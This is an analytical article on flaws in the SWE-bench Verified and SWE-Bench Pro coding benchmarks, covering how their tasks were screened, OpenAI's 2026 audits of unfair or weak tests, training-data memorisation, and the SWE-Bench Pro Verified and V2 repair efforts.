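To choose the final 500, OpenAI first took as many as possible of the surviving tasks estimated to take more than an hour, then filled the remaining places at random from the shorter ones. This preference for longer tasks made little difference because OpenAI had to leave out only about 39 of the roughly 539 surviving tasks.

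| Estimated time to fix | Tasks in SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Less than 15 minutes | 196 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 |
| More than 4 hours | 3 |

The earlier filtering had a much larger effect on the mix. Annotators expected 22.2 percent of the tasks in the random sample of 1,699, or about 377, to take more than an hour. Only 45 of the final 500 are in that range. If OpenAI included every long task that survived, as its procedure suggests, about 12 percent of long tasks passed the screening, compared with about 37 percent of shorter ones.

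A plausible reason for this difference is that a larger change introduces more functions, messages and design choices, any of which can end up in a test. In the cleaned-up data of *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, the average reference fix was 78 lines long when all three annotators objected to the tests and 14 lines when all three accepted them, which fits this explanation. An annotator might also be more suspicious of a large pull request because it takes longer to understand.

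As a result, SWE-bench Verified consists mostly of small, clearly described repairs. Brand and Denain found that the reference fix changes an average of 5 lines in tasks rated under 15 minutes, 14 lines in tasks rated 15 minutes to an hour, and 50 lines in tasks rated one to four hours. Working engineers regularly deal with tasks whose scope is unclear, and Brand and Denain point out that the screening removed tasks of this kind that an engineer with more context might have solved.

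### What the change in scores meant

In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o, then one of its leading models, on both benchmarks. The model resolved 16 percent of the tasks in the original SWE-bench and 33.2 percent of those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI stopped reporting results on Verified in February 2026.

Both results used Agentless, a scaffold, which is the software around a model that determines what information it receives and which steps it can take. Agentless has the model find the faulty code, repair it and check the repair, in that fixed order. The choice of scaffold could matter almost as much as the choice of benchmark. Xia and colleagues list results for GPT-4o on Verified from 23.2 percent with SWE-agent to 38.8 percent with Agentless. OpenAI ran each scaffold only once, with default or documented settings, which may explain why its Agentless score was lower.

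OpenAI took the doubled score as support for its suspicion that SWE-bench underestimated agents. But the new benchmark also had a larger share of quick tasks, and a model will score higher on an easier set even if every task in both sets is sound. The published figures put a limit on part of this effect. Tasks rated under an hour made up 77.8 percent of the original benchmark and 91 percent of Verified. Suppose GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, which makes the effect as large as possible. Its score on the shorter ones would then have been 16 / 0.778, or about 20.6 percent, and the new mix would have raised its total to

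0.91 × 20.6 ≈ 18.7 percent.

The smaller share of long tasks therefore explains less than 3 of the 17 points. A shift towards easier tasks among those that take under an hour could explain more.

To check whether scores were higher on Verified only because it contained more quick tasks, OpenAI compared scores within each of the four time brackets, averaged over several scaffolds. If that were the only reason, the scores within each bracket would stay the same. They stayed about the same between the original SWE-bench and SWE-bench Lite, whose tasks had been selected to make the benchmark easier, but rose between the original and Verified. OpenAI concluded that the screening had removed impossible tasks at every level of difficulty, not just the hard ones.

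The comparison with Lite makes this check more convincing because it shows that a benchmark can become easier without scores rising within the brackets. The evidence is strongest for the two shorter brackets, where OpenAI says the effect is clearest, and weaker for the two longer ones, which contain only 45 Verified tasks in total.

The time estimates are unreliable, though. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) tested them by having engineers attempt six Verified tasks. The four tasks in the under-15-minute bracket took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, and the two in the one-to-four-hour bracket took between two and three hours. Six tasks are too few to measure the error precisely, and the engineers may have known the codebases less well than the estimates assume. Still, if one bracket can contain both an 8-minute task and an 84-minute task, the screening could have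 removed mainly the harder tasks within it, which would have raised scores even if none of the removed tasks were impossible.

The check also cannot distinguish an impossible task from one that is vague but solvable. Annotators estimated the time as though any hopelessly ambiguous issue had already been clarified, so a two-line fix with a confusing description could fall in the shortest bracket. Removing that task would raise the bracket's score even if a good engineer could have worked out what the issue's author wanted.

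GPT-4o solved some of the tasks that OpenAI removed. The tasks that passed screening made up 31.7 percent of the sample. If GPT-4o's 33.2 percent success rate on the final 500 also applies to the few other tasks that passed, then these tasks contributed about 10.5 points (0.317 × 33.2) to its original score of 16 percent. The other 5.5 points must have come from the removed tasks, so GPT-4o solved about 8 percent of them. That is about a quarter of its success rate on the tasks that passed, but it would have solved none if all the removed tasks were impossible. Some of the removed tasks were probably sound, and others had tests that rejected certain correct fixes but happened to accept the one GPT-4o wrote.

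## What flaws did the screening miss?

In the six months before February 2026, the record score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent, a gain of 30 tasks. OpenAI re-examined the tasks its models kept failing. On 23 February 2026, it published the results and announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

### The audit of February 2026

OpenAI started by selecting 138 tasks that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 independent runs. With that many runs, bad luck is an unlikely explanation for a failure, since a model with only a 5 percent chance of solving a task would still solve it at least once about 96 percent of the time. The 138 tasks may include some that o3 solved occasionally, because OpenAI does not say what success rate it counted as consistent.

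At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently. If one of them flagged a problem, another team checked it. Watkins told Latent Space that, as far as she knew, the reviewers could compare the models' patches with what the tests required.

| What the reviewers found | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly specific tests that enforce an implementation detail ("narrow") | 35.5% | 49 |
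| Tests of behaviour that the issue does not mention ("wide") | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other material flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No material flaw | 40.6% | 56 |

OpenAI says the flaws make these 82 tasks extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. At the top of the same post, it makes the stronger claim that all 82 have tests that reject correct patches, which the seven tasks in the "other" group may not all support.

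The audit had no comparison group. Engineers who review only failures may become too ready to blame the task. OpenAI could have mixed in some tasks that o3 solved every time and measured how often the same engineers found fault with them. The second team's check reduces the risk of unfair flags, but OpenAI does not report how many flags that team rejected.

### What the 59.4 percent refers to

The 82 flawed tasks are 59.4 percent of the 138 that OpenAI audited, and it is easy to misread this as the share of the whole benchmark that is broken. OpenAI chose those 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them, so they are not a fair sample of the 500. As a share of the benchmark, 82 tasks are

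82 / 500 = 16.4 percent.

If the reviewers judged these tasks correctly, 16.4 percent is a lower bound, because they did not review the other 362. Those tasks can't be impossible, since o3 solves them consistently, but their tests may still be overly specific. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that nearly every leading agent passes even though the tests require an arbitrary choice, such as a fixed order for a list or a particular array shape, because the agents tend to make the same choice as the developers. Their automated judges flagged 5 percent of the tasks that at least nine in ten leading submissions resolve. If 5 percent of the unaudited tasks were flawed, there would be about 100 flawed tasks in total, or one in five.

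Models can still pass some flawed tasks. If no model could pass any of the 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, but Anthropic later reported 93.9 percent for its model Claude Mythos Preview. Even if that model passed all 418 other tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82. It may have guessed what the tests required, worked it out from the code or memorized the original fix, and perhaps the reviewers were too harsh on some tasks. Latent Space therefore overstated the audit's findings when it summarized more than 60 percent of the remaining problems as "unsolvable".

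### What reviewers outside OpenAI found

Anthropic had noticed the problem earlier, when its updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 49 percent. It wrote that some of the model's failures came from making a quick patch where a deeper change was needed. It said other failures felt "a little less fair", because the patch solved the problem but did not match the hidden tests. The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. For example, a patch that repairs only Django's `add` filter, and so fails the integer test in django-13794, could be either kind.

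Brand and Denain's June 2025 review is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. Their deliberately strict estimate of 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark is well below OpenAI's lower bound of 16.4 percent.

They judged 14 of 40 unsolved tasks (35 percent) invalid. They applied that rate to all 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, and estimated that about 6 percent of the benchmark was invalid. The estimate rose to 10 percent when they assumed the same rate for tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved.

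The estimates differ because OpenAI's reviewers found fault with 59 percent of the tasks they examined, while Brand and Denain found fault with 35 percent of theirs, not because of the extrapolation. At a 35 percent rate, 48 of OpenAI's 138 tasks would be flawed, or 9.7 percent of the benchmark, which is within Brand and Denain's range. Chance doesn't easily explain the difference, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 22 to 50 percent if Brand and Denain's 40 tasks were a random sample. The choice of tasks doesn't easily explain it either. Five different submissions had failed Brand and Denain's tasks, so those tasks should, if anything, have more flaws than OpenAI's, which one model solved inconsistently.

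A more likely reason is that OpenAI had more people read each task. Six engineers reviewed each one, and a single flag was enough to trigger a second check. This gave OpenAI more chances to notice a flaw but also more chances to raise a false alarm, so the true figure could lie between the two estimates.

### Why the remaining failures are mostly flawed tasks

As models improve, the same flawed tasks can account for a larger share of their failures. In 2024, GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks, so the 82 flawed ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. By February 2026, the leading agent failed only about 96, and the same 82 could account for as much as 86 percent.

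Let f be the share of tasks that are flawed, p the share of sound tasks that a model solves, and q the share of flawed tasks that it passes. The share of its failures that come from flawed tasks is then

f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + (1 − f)(1 − p)].

As p approaches 1, the second part of the denominator approaches 0, so the fraction approaches 1, however small f is. The table uses OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks and assumes, for illustration, that every model passes one in five of them.

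| Sound tasks solved | Score on the benchmark | Sound tasks failed | Flawed tasks failed | Flawed share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 334 | 66 | 16% |
| 50% | 45% | 209 | 66 | 24% |
| 80% | 70% | 84 | 66 | 44% |
| 90% | 79% | 42 | 66 | 61% |
| 95% | 83% | 21 | 66 | 76% |
| 99% | 86% | 4 | 66 | 94% |

A model that improves from solving 95 percent of sound tasks to 99 percent has eliminated four-fifths of its real mistakes, but its overall score rises by only a little more than 3 points. Passing 17 more flawed tasks would raise the score by as much.

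Aggarwal and Hu found this pattern in the results of the 30 highest-scoring public submissions. Their judges flagged 85 percent of the tasks that none of these submissions resolve, compared with 5 percent of those that nearly all of them resolve. Difficulty explains part of this, because the judges flagged 58 percent of the tasks rated as taking over an hour and 13 percent of those rated as taking under 15 minutes. But at each difficulty level, the submissions' average success rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on flagged tasks than on the others.

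As a result, small differences between leading models' scores are weak evidence of a difference in programming ability. The Latent Space host joked that the AI companies were taking turns raising the record by 0.1 points, which is half a task on a 500-task benchmark. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had gained in the previous six months. Glaese told Latent Space that at this level, the benchmark was starting to measure whether an agent can "correctly guess how to name a specific function".

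### Why three annotators let them through

OpenAI removed any task that even one annotator objected to. Since pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 are in Verified, every annotator who saw them must have rated the issue and the tests 0 or 1 and reported no other major problem. This is surprising for pylint-4551, because the required name `get_annotation` is the kind of detail that OpenAI's instructions had told annotators to look for.

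A rough calculation suggests that such oversights were common. About 539 tasks survived the screening, and if 16.4 percent of them were flawed, all three annotators had missed the problem in about 88. Suppose that every one of the roughly 1,160 removed tasks was flawed too. The annotators would then have let through 88 flawed tasks out of 1,248, or 7 percent. If they made their mistakes independently, each of them missed a share m of the flawed tasks, where

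m³ = 0.07, so m ≈ 0.41.

This assumption is generous to the annotators. If only half of the removed tasks were really flawed, each annotator missed about 51 percent.

**The annotators had seen the reference fix.** This may have made the developers' choices seem obvious to them. Aggarwal and Hu tested for this effect in language models by running their automated judges with and without the reference fix. Including or omitting the fix changed the verdict on five tasks, while repeating the same run changed it on six. The judges caught 87 percent of the known overly specific tests with the fix and 81 percent without it, a difference too small to mean much.

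People may be easier to influence than these models, but the annotators rejected many tests after reading the fix. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* gives the example of django-15869, an issue that asks the developers to deprecate the `length_is` template filter. The test requires the exact text of the warning. Annotators judged the test unfair even though they had seen that text in the reference fix.

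The annotators were new to the codebases, which probably caused some mistakes but does not explain the two best-known ones. Anyone can search an issue for the name `get_annotation`, and the description of the pull request behind sympy-18199 lists the three issues it fixes. Specialist knowledge would help with subtler questions, such as whether someone who asks for a missing root would also expect support for composite moduli. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 31 percent of the tasks from SymPy and 20 percent of those from Django. This difference would make sense if annotators had more trouble with mathematical code, but the margins of error overlap.

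**OpenAI accepted tasks with a label of 1.** A task could therefore be kept even if all three annotators noticed an unstated requirement, as long as they decided that only an unusual solution would fail it. That could explain some of the milder flaws. But OpenAI describes the 82 tasks as close to impossible, and on its own scale, tests that make a task close to impossible deserve a 2 or 3, so any annotator who gave them a 1 misjudged them.

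**Watkins's explanation was that the screeners had no good alternative patches to compare.** In 2024, GPT-4o solved only a third of Verified, so a failed patch was usually wrong. By 2026, an auditor could run a working patch for pylint-4551 and see it fail with the error "cannot import name 'get_annotation'". How OpenAI found the problem also supports this explanation. According to Latent Space, staff looked into how GPT-5.2 had solved supposedly unsolvable tasks and found that its written reasoning included requirements nobody had given it.

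Still, a careful reader can find many of these flaws without any such patch. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the issue and the tests. They agreed with OpenAI's annotators on 65 of the 67 tasks whose tests all three annotators had rejected.

**Many developers consider such tests normal.** This explanation has the best support. Two researchers later discarded 148 (22 percent) of the 660 tasks whose tests no annotator had faulted, mostly because the tests required exact error messages. Careless annotators would have missed a wider variety of problems, and all three would seldom have missed the same one. Developers do disagree about such tests, as django-15869 shows, but a task stayed in whenever all three of its annotators happened to tolerate them.

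The 22 percent figure also supports the audit. Model failure was not a criterion for choosing those 660 tasks, but the share with unfair tests was still higher than OpenAI's 16.4 percent.

### OpenAI stops reporting the score

OpenAI abandoned Verified because too many of its tests reject correct patches and because models have seen the answers in training. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the issue for at least some tasks. These problems make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the issue doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that writes an equally good fix of its own. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it advised other developers to stop reporting Verified scores too.

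Glaese was more positive in the interview, calling Verified a strong benchmark for its time and saying that it still usefully measures whether a model can turn a GitHub issue into a working patch. OpenAI no longer trusted further improvements above about 80 percent. When a model scores 40 percent, most of its failures are real, so a rise to 60 percent would still mean a lot.

According to Latent Space, SWE-bench's creators thought that scores could still rise, with a ceiling between 87 and 95 percent, which would leave 25 to 65 tasks out of reach. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9 percent suggests that they were right about how high scores could go. It doesn't resolve OpenAI's objection, which concerns what a model has to do to earn the last points.

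Anthropic continued to publish its results. In a footnote to the release of Claude Opus 4.7, quoted in *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, it said that its checks had flagged some problems as possibly memorised and that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 "holds" without them. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* complains that Anthropic did not identify those problems. The footnote also does not address the unfair tests, on which a model can gain points by guessing well, without memorising anything.

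Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still runs it and cites the estimate of 5 to 10 percent. It deletes each project's later history so that models cannot look up the fix, and blocks network access. It also tells the agent in the prompt not to change the tests. Epoch AI explains that an agent might otherwise rename a method or change the type of data it returns, which can be good programming but would fail the original tests. The instruction may prevent some false rejections, but it cannot help an agent guess a name that does not exist yet.

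Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its findings without labels for the individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can drop the 82 flawed tasks and score models on the other 418. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, the unstated requirements in its tests, and a separate score for any cleaner subset.

OpenAI told developers to move to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. Latent Space noted that Google's Gemini 3 was ahead of OpenAI's own models on it. OpenAI withdrew the advice five months later.

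## Did written requirements and repairs solve the problem in SWE-Bench Pro?

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI removed unclear issues. For SWE-Bench Pro, released in September 2025, Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, kept unclear tasks and had annotators write down the missing details. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the company's page about the benchmark, the added text is enough "to reproduce the gold patch without prescribing an implementation". Those two aims conflict whenever a hidden test depends on how the original developer happened to write the gold patch.

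### What the annotators added

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,865 tasks from 41 codebases. The later audits and repairs all concern the 731 public tasks, which come from 11 open-source projects. The benchmark leaves out trivial fixes, so the average reference fix changes 107 lines across four files.

A task description in SWE-Bench Pro has up to three parts:

- The problem statement reads like a GitHub issue, but the annotators wrote it afterwards, using the commit, the pull request and any original issue.
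- The requirements list behaviour that the tests check. If a test looks for a particular log message, the requirements give its exact text.
- The interface gives the name, file, inputs and outputs of each public function or class that the reference fix creates or changes.

In one case, the annotators started from a commit message that read "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", with no further description, and turned it into a full bug report with steps to reproduce the problem and a list of expected behaviours. Unlike most people who file issues, the annotators already knew the fix when they wrote these problem statements.

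Another example comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. The problem statement calls for adding Google Books as a backup source of book information. The requirements add that a function named `stage_from_google_books` must fetch and store the information, and that the program must log a warning and store nothing if Google returns more than one match. Without the requirements, no agent could be sure of choosing that function name. An interface entry like this would also have fixed pylint-4551, the Verified task whose tests import `get_annotation`.

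Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the added text by removing the requirements and the interface. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9 to 8.4 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7 to 8.2 percent. Without the added text, GPT-5 solved about 128 fewer tasks, a drop of two-thirds.

They attribute the drop to false rejections. Without the added text, agents build a feature in more varied ways, and the tests accept only a few of them. A single missing name can cause a drop this large. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) studied SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones, and found that withholding one hidden name from the reference solution stopped the related tests from compiling in 126 of 128 cases.

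But the requirements also tell an agent which cases to handle and which files to change, which would help even if the tests accepted every correct fix. The experiment removed both kinds of help at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop. Regrading the failed patches by hand would have separated the two effects. Deng and colleagues also say that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 8 percent. They acknowledge that, with the full text, the benchmark measures how well models carry out detailed instructions "rather than their ability to resolve ambiguity".

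### When the text gives away the design

The Open Library interface has eight entries. Four describe two classes of background worker and their methods, including one that collects up to ten Amazon requests and sends them together. The problem statement does not mention workers. They come from the way the original developer reorganised the code, so an agent that reads the interface no longer has to work out how to divide the feature into parts. Deng and colleagues say the requirements never contain code and "don't leak solutions". The requirements in this example contain no code, but the text reveals much of the design.

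Details that no test checks are harder to justify, since they don't prevent false rejections. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, Jonathan Gabor audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Gabor gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate the test coverage from 1 to 5. Gabor later published a similar audit of 100 randomly chosen public tasks from SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, the day after OpenAI recommended that benchmark.

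Gabor found many cases of "requirements inflation", in which the requirements specify far more than an agent needs to pass the tests. In tutanota-09c277, from the encrypted email service Tutanota, the tests cover the core functionality, but the requirements also prescribe implementation details that no test checks. Such details steer agents towards the developer's solution without making the grading fairer.

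Lenient tests were another common problem. The statement for NodeBB-a91721, a task from a program for running web forums, requires that people be able to register with only an invitation token and no email address. Both tests supply an email address, so neither checks the central request. Written requirements can't fix this, because the statement already specifies the behaviour and the tests don't check for it. In a task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the test even requires the wrong behaviour.

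### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

The leading score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI published an audit of these tasks in July 2026. An automated filter used the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks (39 percent) for review. Two reviews of those tasks then ran in parallel.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task in its own repository, where they could run tests and look at common failures. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task from the problem statement, the tests and the reference fix before seeing the filter's analysis. Disagreements went to further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI's final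 estimate was about 30 percent.

OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Likely effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | They enforce implementation details that the description omits | Correct fixes can fail |
| Underspecified prompt | It omits a requirement that an agent could not reasonably infer | Correct fixes can fail |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete fixes can pass |
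| Misleading prompt | It points towards the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Agents that follow the instructions can fail |

The Decoder describes a misleading prompt from Open Library in which the description asks for one space but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the description fails. This kind of error is a side effect of adding written requirements, because the more exact details annotators write down, the more chances they have to copy one wrongly.

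The two reviews agreed on the category of flaw in 74 percent of cases. They differed most over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent. Models may detect a test that rejects a working patch more easily than one that omits a needed check, because the rejection appears in the log.

Like the Verified audit, this one had no comparison group. The engineers judged 87 percent of the flagged tasks broken, but nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the total could be too high or too low. Aggarwal and Hu ran their two automated judges on all 731 tasks and flagged 35 percent, compared with 23 percent of Verified. The judges had read the requirements and the interface, so they flagged only problems that the added text did not cover. But Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be fair, so they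 could not measure how often the judges were wrong.

As on Verified, models can pass some of the broken tasks. The leading model scored 80.3 percent, which means it passed 587 tasks. OpenAI's agents judged 200 tasks broken, about 30 of them mainly because of low-coverage tests, which are easy to pass. If the model had passed those 30 and every task not judged broken, its total would have been only about 561. It must therefore have passed at least 26 or so tasks whose main flaw was one of the other three.

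OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Ding's results on four other benchmarks give some support to this idea. When the task descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, a third or more of the tasks depended on details missing from the description. Almost none did when people had screened the tasks or written them for their tests. But people had also screened the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, so screening alone doesn't guarantee that descriptions include the necessary details.

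### Two repairs with opposite rules

Two groups set out to repair the public tasks instead of replacing them. Zheng, Shang and colleagues released SWE-Bench Pro Verified in September 2026, and Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October.

According to Aggarwal and Hu, SWE-Bench Pro Verified began with 119 tasks that people had publicly reported as faulty, and its creators revised 102 of them. In 75 of these, the tests were too narrow, enforcing particular strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) add in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that the project checked its revisions by having models attempt the tasks, blocked access to sites that host code, and hid files that could reveal the tests.

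Dan and colleagues say they never change a hidden test to match the task description, and list this as one of four differences between the two projects. This implies that some hidden tests in SWE-Bench Pro Verified were changed in this way.

Starting from complaints is efficient, but it leaves out many tasks. If OpenAI's agents were right about 200 broken tasks, at least 98 of them were not among the 102 revised. A trial run is also a weak check of a revised task, since a model may pass because it memorized the original fix or because the new test accepts incorrect solutions.

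For V2, Dan and colleagues required each description to state any behaviour that the reference fix adds and a hidden test checks, but not to explain how the fix implements it. They left the hidden tests unchanged, except for one assertion they added to a test that was too weak. They discarded tasks whose tests were themselves at fault.

Language models first looked for problems in the tasks in two ways. In one audit, an agent compared each description with the tests and the reference fix without running anything. After a human check, this audit flagged 161 tasks. In the other, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 attempted every task in several setups, and a model then judged whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The second audit flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first had missed and whose faults showed up only when a working patch failed the tests.

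Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours, about two per task, deciding whether the flags on these 200 tasks were justified. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks. Most of the rejected flags (26) were for descriptions that supposedly gave away the solution. This is a reason for some caution about Gabor's audit, which also relied on a language model to decide when requirements went too far.

### What blind re-implementation can show

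When an engineer edited a description, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to write a solution from the new text. The edit went into V2 only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

Having an engineer write a fix is a better check than a trial run by a model, because the engineer is unlikely to have memorised the original fix. It also produces a real alternative fix, which the annotators who screened Verified had to imagine.

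However, one successful attempt doesn't prove that a test is fair. Suppose a test still rejects 30 percent of the correct fixes that engineers would write from the new text. The second engineer would pass it 70 percent of the time, and the flawed repair would be accepted. Requiring two independent engineers to pass would only lower that to 49 percent (0.7²).

The check also can't detect a description that gives away too much, because the second engineer is more likely to pass when the description closely follows the reference fix. Only the rule against describing the implementation prevents such descriptions, and applying it often takes judgment about whether a sentence describes behaviour or implementation. One description from Tutanota specified a change to the error handling around a particular call in the `decrypt` function. The repaired version specifies which error the rest of the program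 must receive when decryption fails, and the agent has to find the right place in the code.

It is also unclear how many edits went through this check. Dan and colleagues say in their summary that a second engineer verified every revised description. In their detailed account, they describe blind re-implementation as part of the engineers' review, but they don't mention a blind check for another 116 descriptions changed in a final review of the whole set. That final review produced 94 of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements.

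### What the V2 team repaired and discarded

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. They counted each task once, under the defect that its main edit addressed.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
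| The tests check too little, or incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading setup or environment can decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 tasks make up 66 percent of the public benchmark, but nearly half of them needed changes only to the scripts and lists used to run the tests, so the total does not show that two-thirds of the tasks were unfair. For example, in four projects written in Go, the grader had been running tests for the whole codebase, and the team limited it to the relevant part. This change prevents crashes and timeouts but is unrelated to the task descriptions.

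The first, second and fourth rows match OpenAI's four types of flaw most closely. They add up to 190 tasks, or 26 percent, which is close to the 27.4 percent that OpenAI's agents found. The two organisations have different interests but arrived at similar totals, although their lists may contain different tasks.

Annotators had written requirements for every task, but 141 tasks (19 percent) still had tests that depended on something unstated (first row). Most repairs were short additions, such as an exact value, a string, an ordering or a function signature. The team was able to keep 119 of the 141 tasks by improving the text alone. For the other 22, the team decided that it could not state what the test required without giving away the solution, because the test checked how the developer had written the code.

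Contradictions could be just as hard to fix. In a discarded task from webclients, the code behind Proton's web applications, the interface declares that a function takes an `Element` object, but the test passes it a `Document` object. The team's rule did not allow rewriting a description to match a wrong test, so the team could not fix the task by changing the interface.

The engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded 33 tasks with weak tests and repaired only one. In one such task, from flipt, the tests for a new cache, which stores data for quick reuse, check only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes.

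### One missing suffix

A repair can need very little text, as in a task from vuls, a program that scans computers for known security problems. The agent has to make vuls list the applications installed on a Mac. Each application is a folder whose name ends in `.app`, and a file inside it normally gives the application's name.

The hidden test includes an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name fields can't be read. The test passes only if vuls reports the name as "Sample". The reference fix gets this name by removing the `.app` suffix from the folder's name.

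The instruction in the original description was to keep names exactly as the system returned them and remove only surrounding spaces. Some agents reported "Sample.app", while others kept the error text the system had returned in place of a name. Both readings are defensible, and if anything the instruction discourages removing the ".app" suffix. No run passed before the repair.

The new description tells the agent to use the folder's name "with its .app extension removed" and to leave other unreadable fields empty. Dan and colleagues then tried five systems, and all of them solved the task. The test had not changed, and the agents still had to find the applications, read their files and connect the new code to the rest of the scanner. The only difference was that they no longer had to guess whether the developer wanted "Sample" or "Sample.app".

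Dan and colleagues give a wider count in the caption to this example: "Of 27 instruction repairs, 18 were failed by every v1 configuration." They add that "15 are now solved by all frontier systems". It is unclear whether those 15 are among the 18 or among all 27. If they are among all 27, they could include the nine tasks that at least one v1 configuration had already solved, so as few as six of the 18 may now be solved by all frontier systems.

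The count still suggests that the repairs mattered. Some of the change could come from chance or from newer models, since the audits chose tasks that agents had failed. But a capable agent rarely fails a fair task in every setup by chance. Memorization can't easily explain the change either, because Claude Opus 5 took part before and after the repairs and had memorized the same code each time.

### How to read a score of 99.4 percent

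Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4 percent of V2, or all but four of the 642 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1 percent. The weakest of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested, built on Claude Haiku 5.5, solves 87.2 percent. The agents had network access only to the model itself, so they could not download the original fixes.

Opus 5's score of 99.4 percent on V2 puts a limit on how many unfair tests can remain. If V2 still had 30 tasks whose tests accepted only half of all correct fixes, Opus 5 would be expected to fail about 15 of them, but it failed only four tasks in total. Some overly specific tests may remain where Opus 5 happens to make the same choices as the original developers or remembers their fix, which is possible because the public code predates the models. The score also can't reveal tests that are too weak, because weak tests make tasks easier to pass.

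The repairs may not account for all of the 19-point difference between this figure and the 80.3 percent that OpenAI reported in July, because the models had also improved, the grader had changed, and V2 had fewer tasks.

The effect of the smaller set is easy to bound. The July leader passed 587 tasks and failed 144. If every one of the 89 discarded tasks had been among its failures, its score on the remaining 642 would have been

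587 / 642 = 91.4 percent.

Dropping tasks can therefore explain at most 11 of the 19 points. The real effect was probably much smaller, because 33 of the discarded tasks had weak tests that the July leader would often have passed. The objection that V2 looks good because the team dropped the worst cases is fair for the 27 tasks whose unstated requirements or contradictions the team could not repair. V2 shows only that better text can fix most tasks with such problems.

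The objection that fuller descriptions make tasks easier is harder to dismiss. In the vuls task, the new text specified an arbitrary choice, and guessing "Sample" would not have shown engineering skill. But V2 scores also don't measure the ability to work out missing requirements, which might be part of the job in other tasks, for example when a careful developer would find the answer in neighbouring functions.

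The benchmark's Hard split contains 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. After selecting them, the team edited the descriptions of 39 in its final review. Some of the tasks may have been hard partly because their descriptions were incomplete, though the number of edits may also reflect closer review. Opus 5 now solves 50 of the 51 tasks and Haiku 5.5 solves 27, so the split still separates stronger systems from weaker ones.

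*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) handles missing details differently. It takes 25 tasks from each of three benchmarks, including SWE-Bench Pro, whose instructions it describes as "fully specified". A simulated user introduces each task and holds the requirements, so the agent has to work with the user over several turns. This is closer to real work, where a developer who isn't sure about a suffix can ask. Unlike in SWE-Bench Pro, an agent can also fail because it communicates badly.

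Repairs may matter less for rankings than for scores. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and released a corrected version. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their order hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.958, where 1 is an identical order). Such defects matter little to a buyer who only wants to know which agent is better, but someone who needs to know what an agent can do, as OpenAI does for its safety decisions, could underestimate its score by up to 12 points.

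Nine of the V2 paper's 11 authors work at Scale AI, which made the original benchmark, and Jeff Da was a lead author of both. Scale has an interest in people continuing to use the benchmark. Still, the paper reports more defects than OpenAI did, and its count of comparable flaws is almost the same as OpenAI's.

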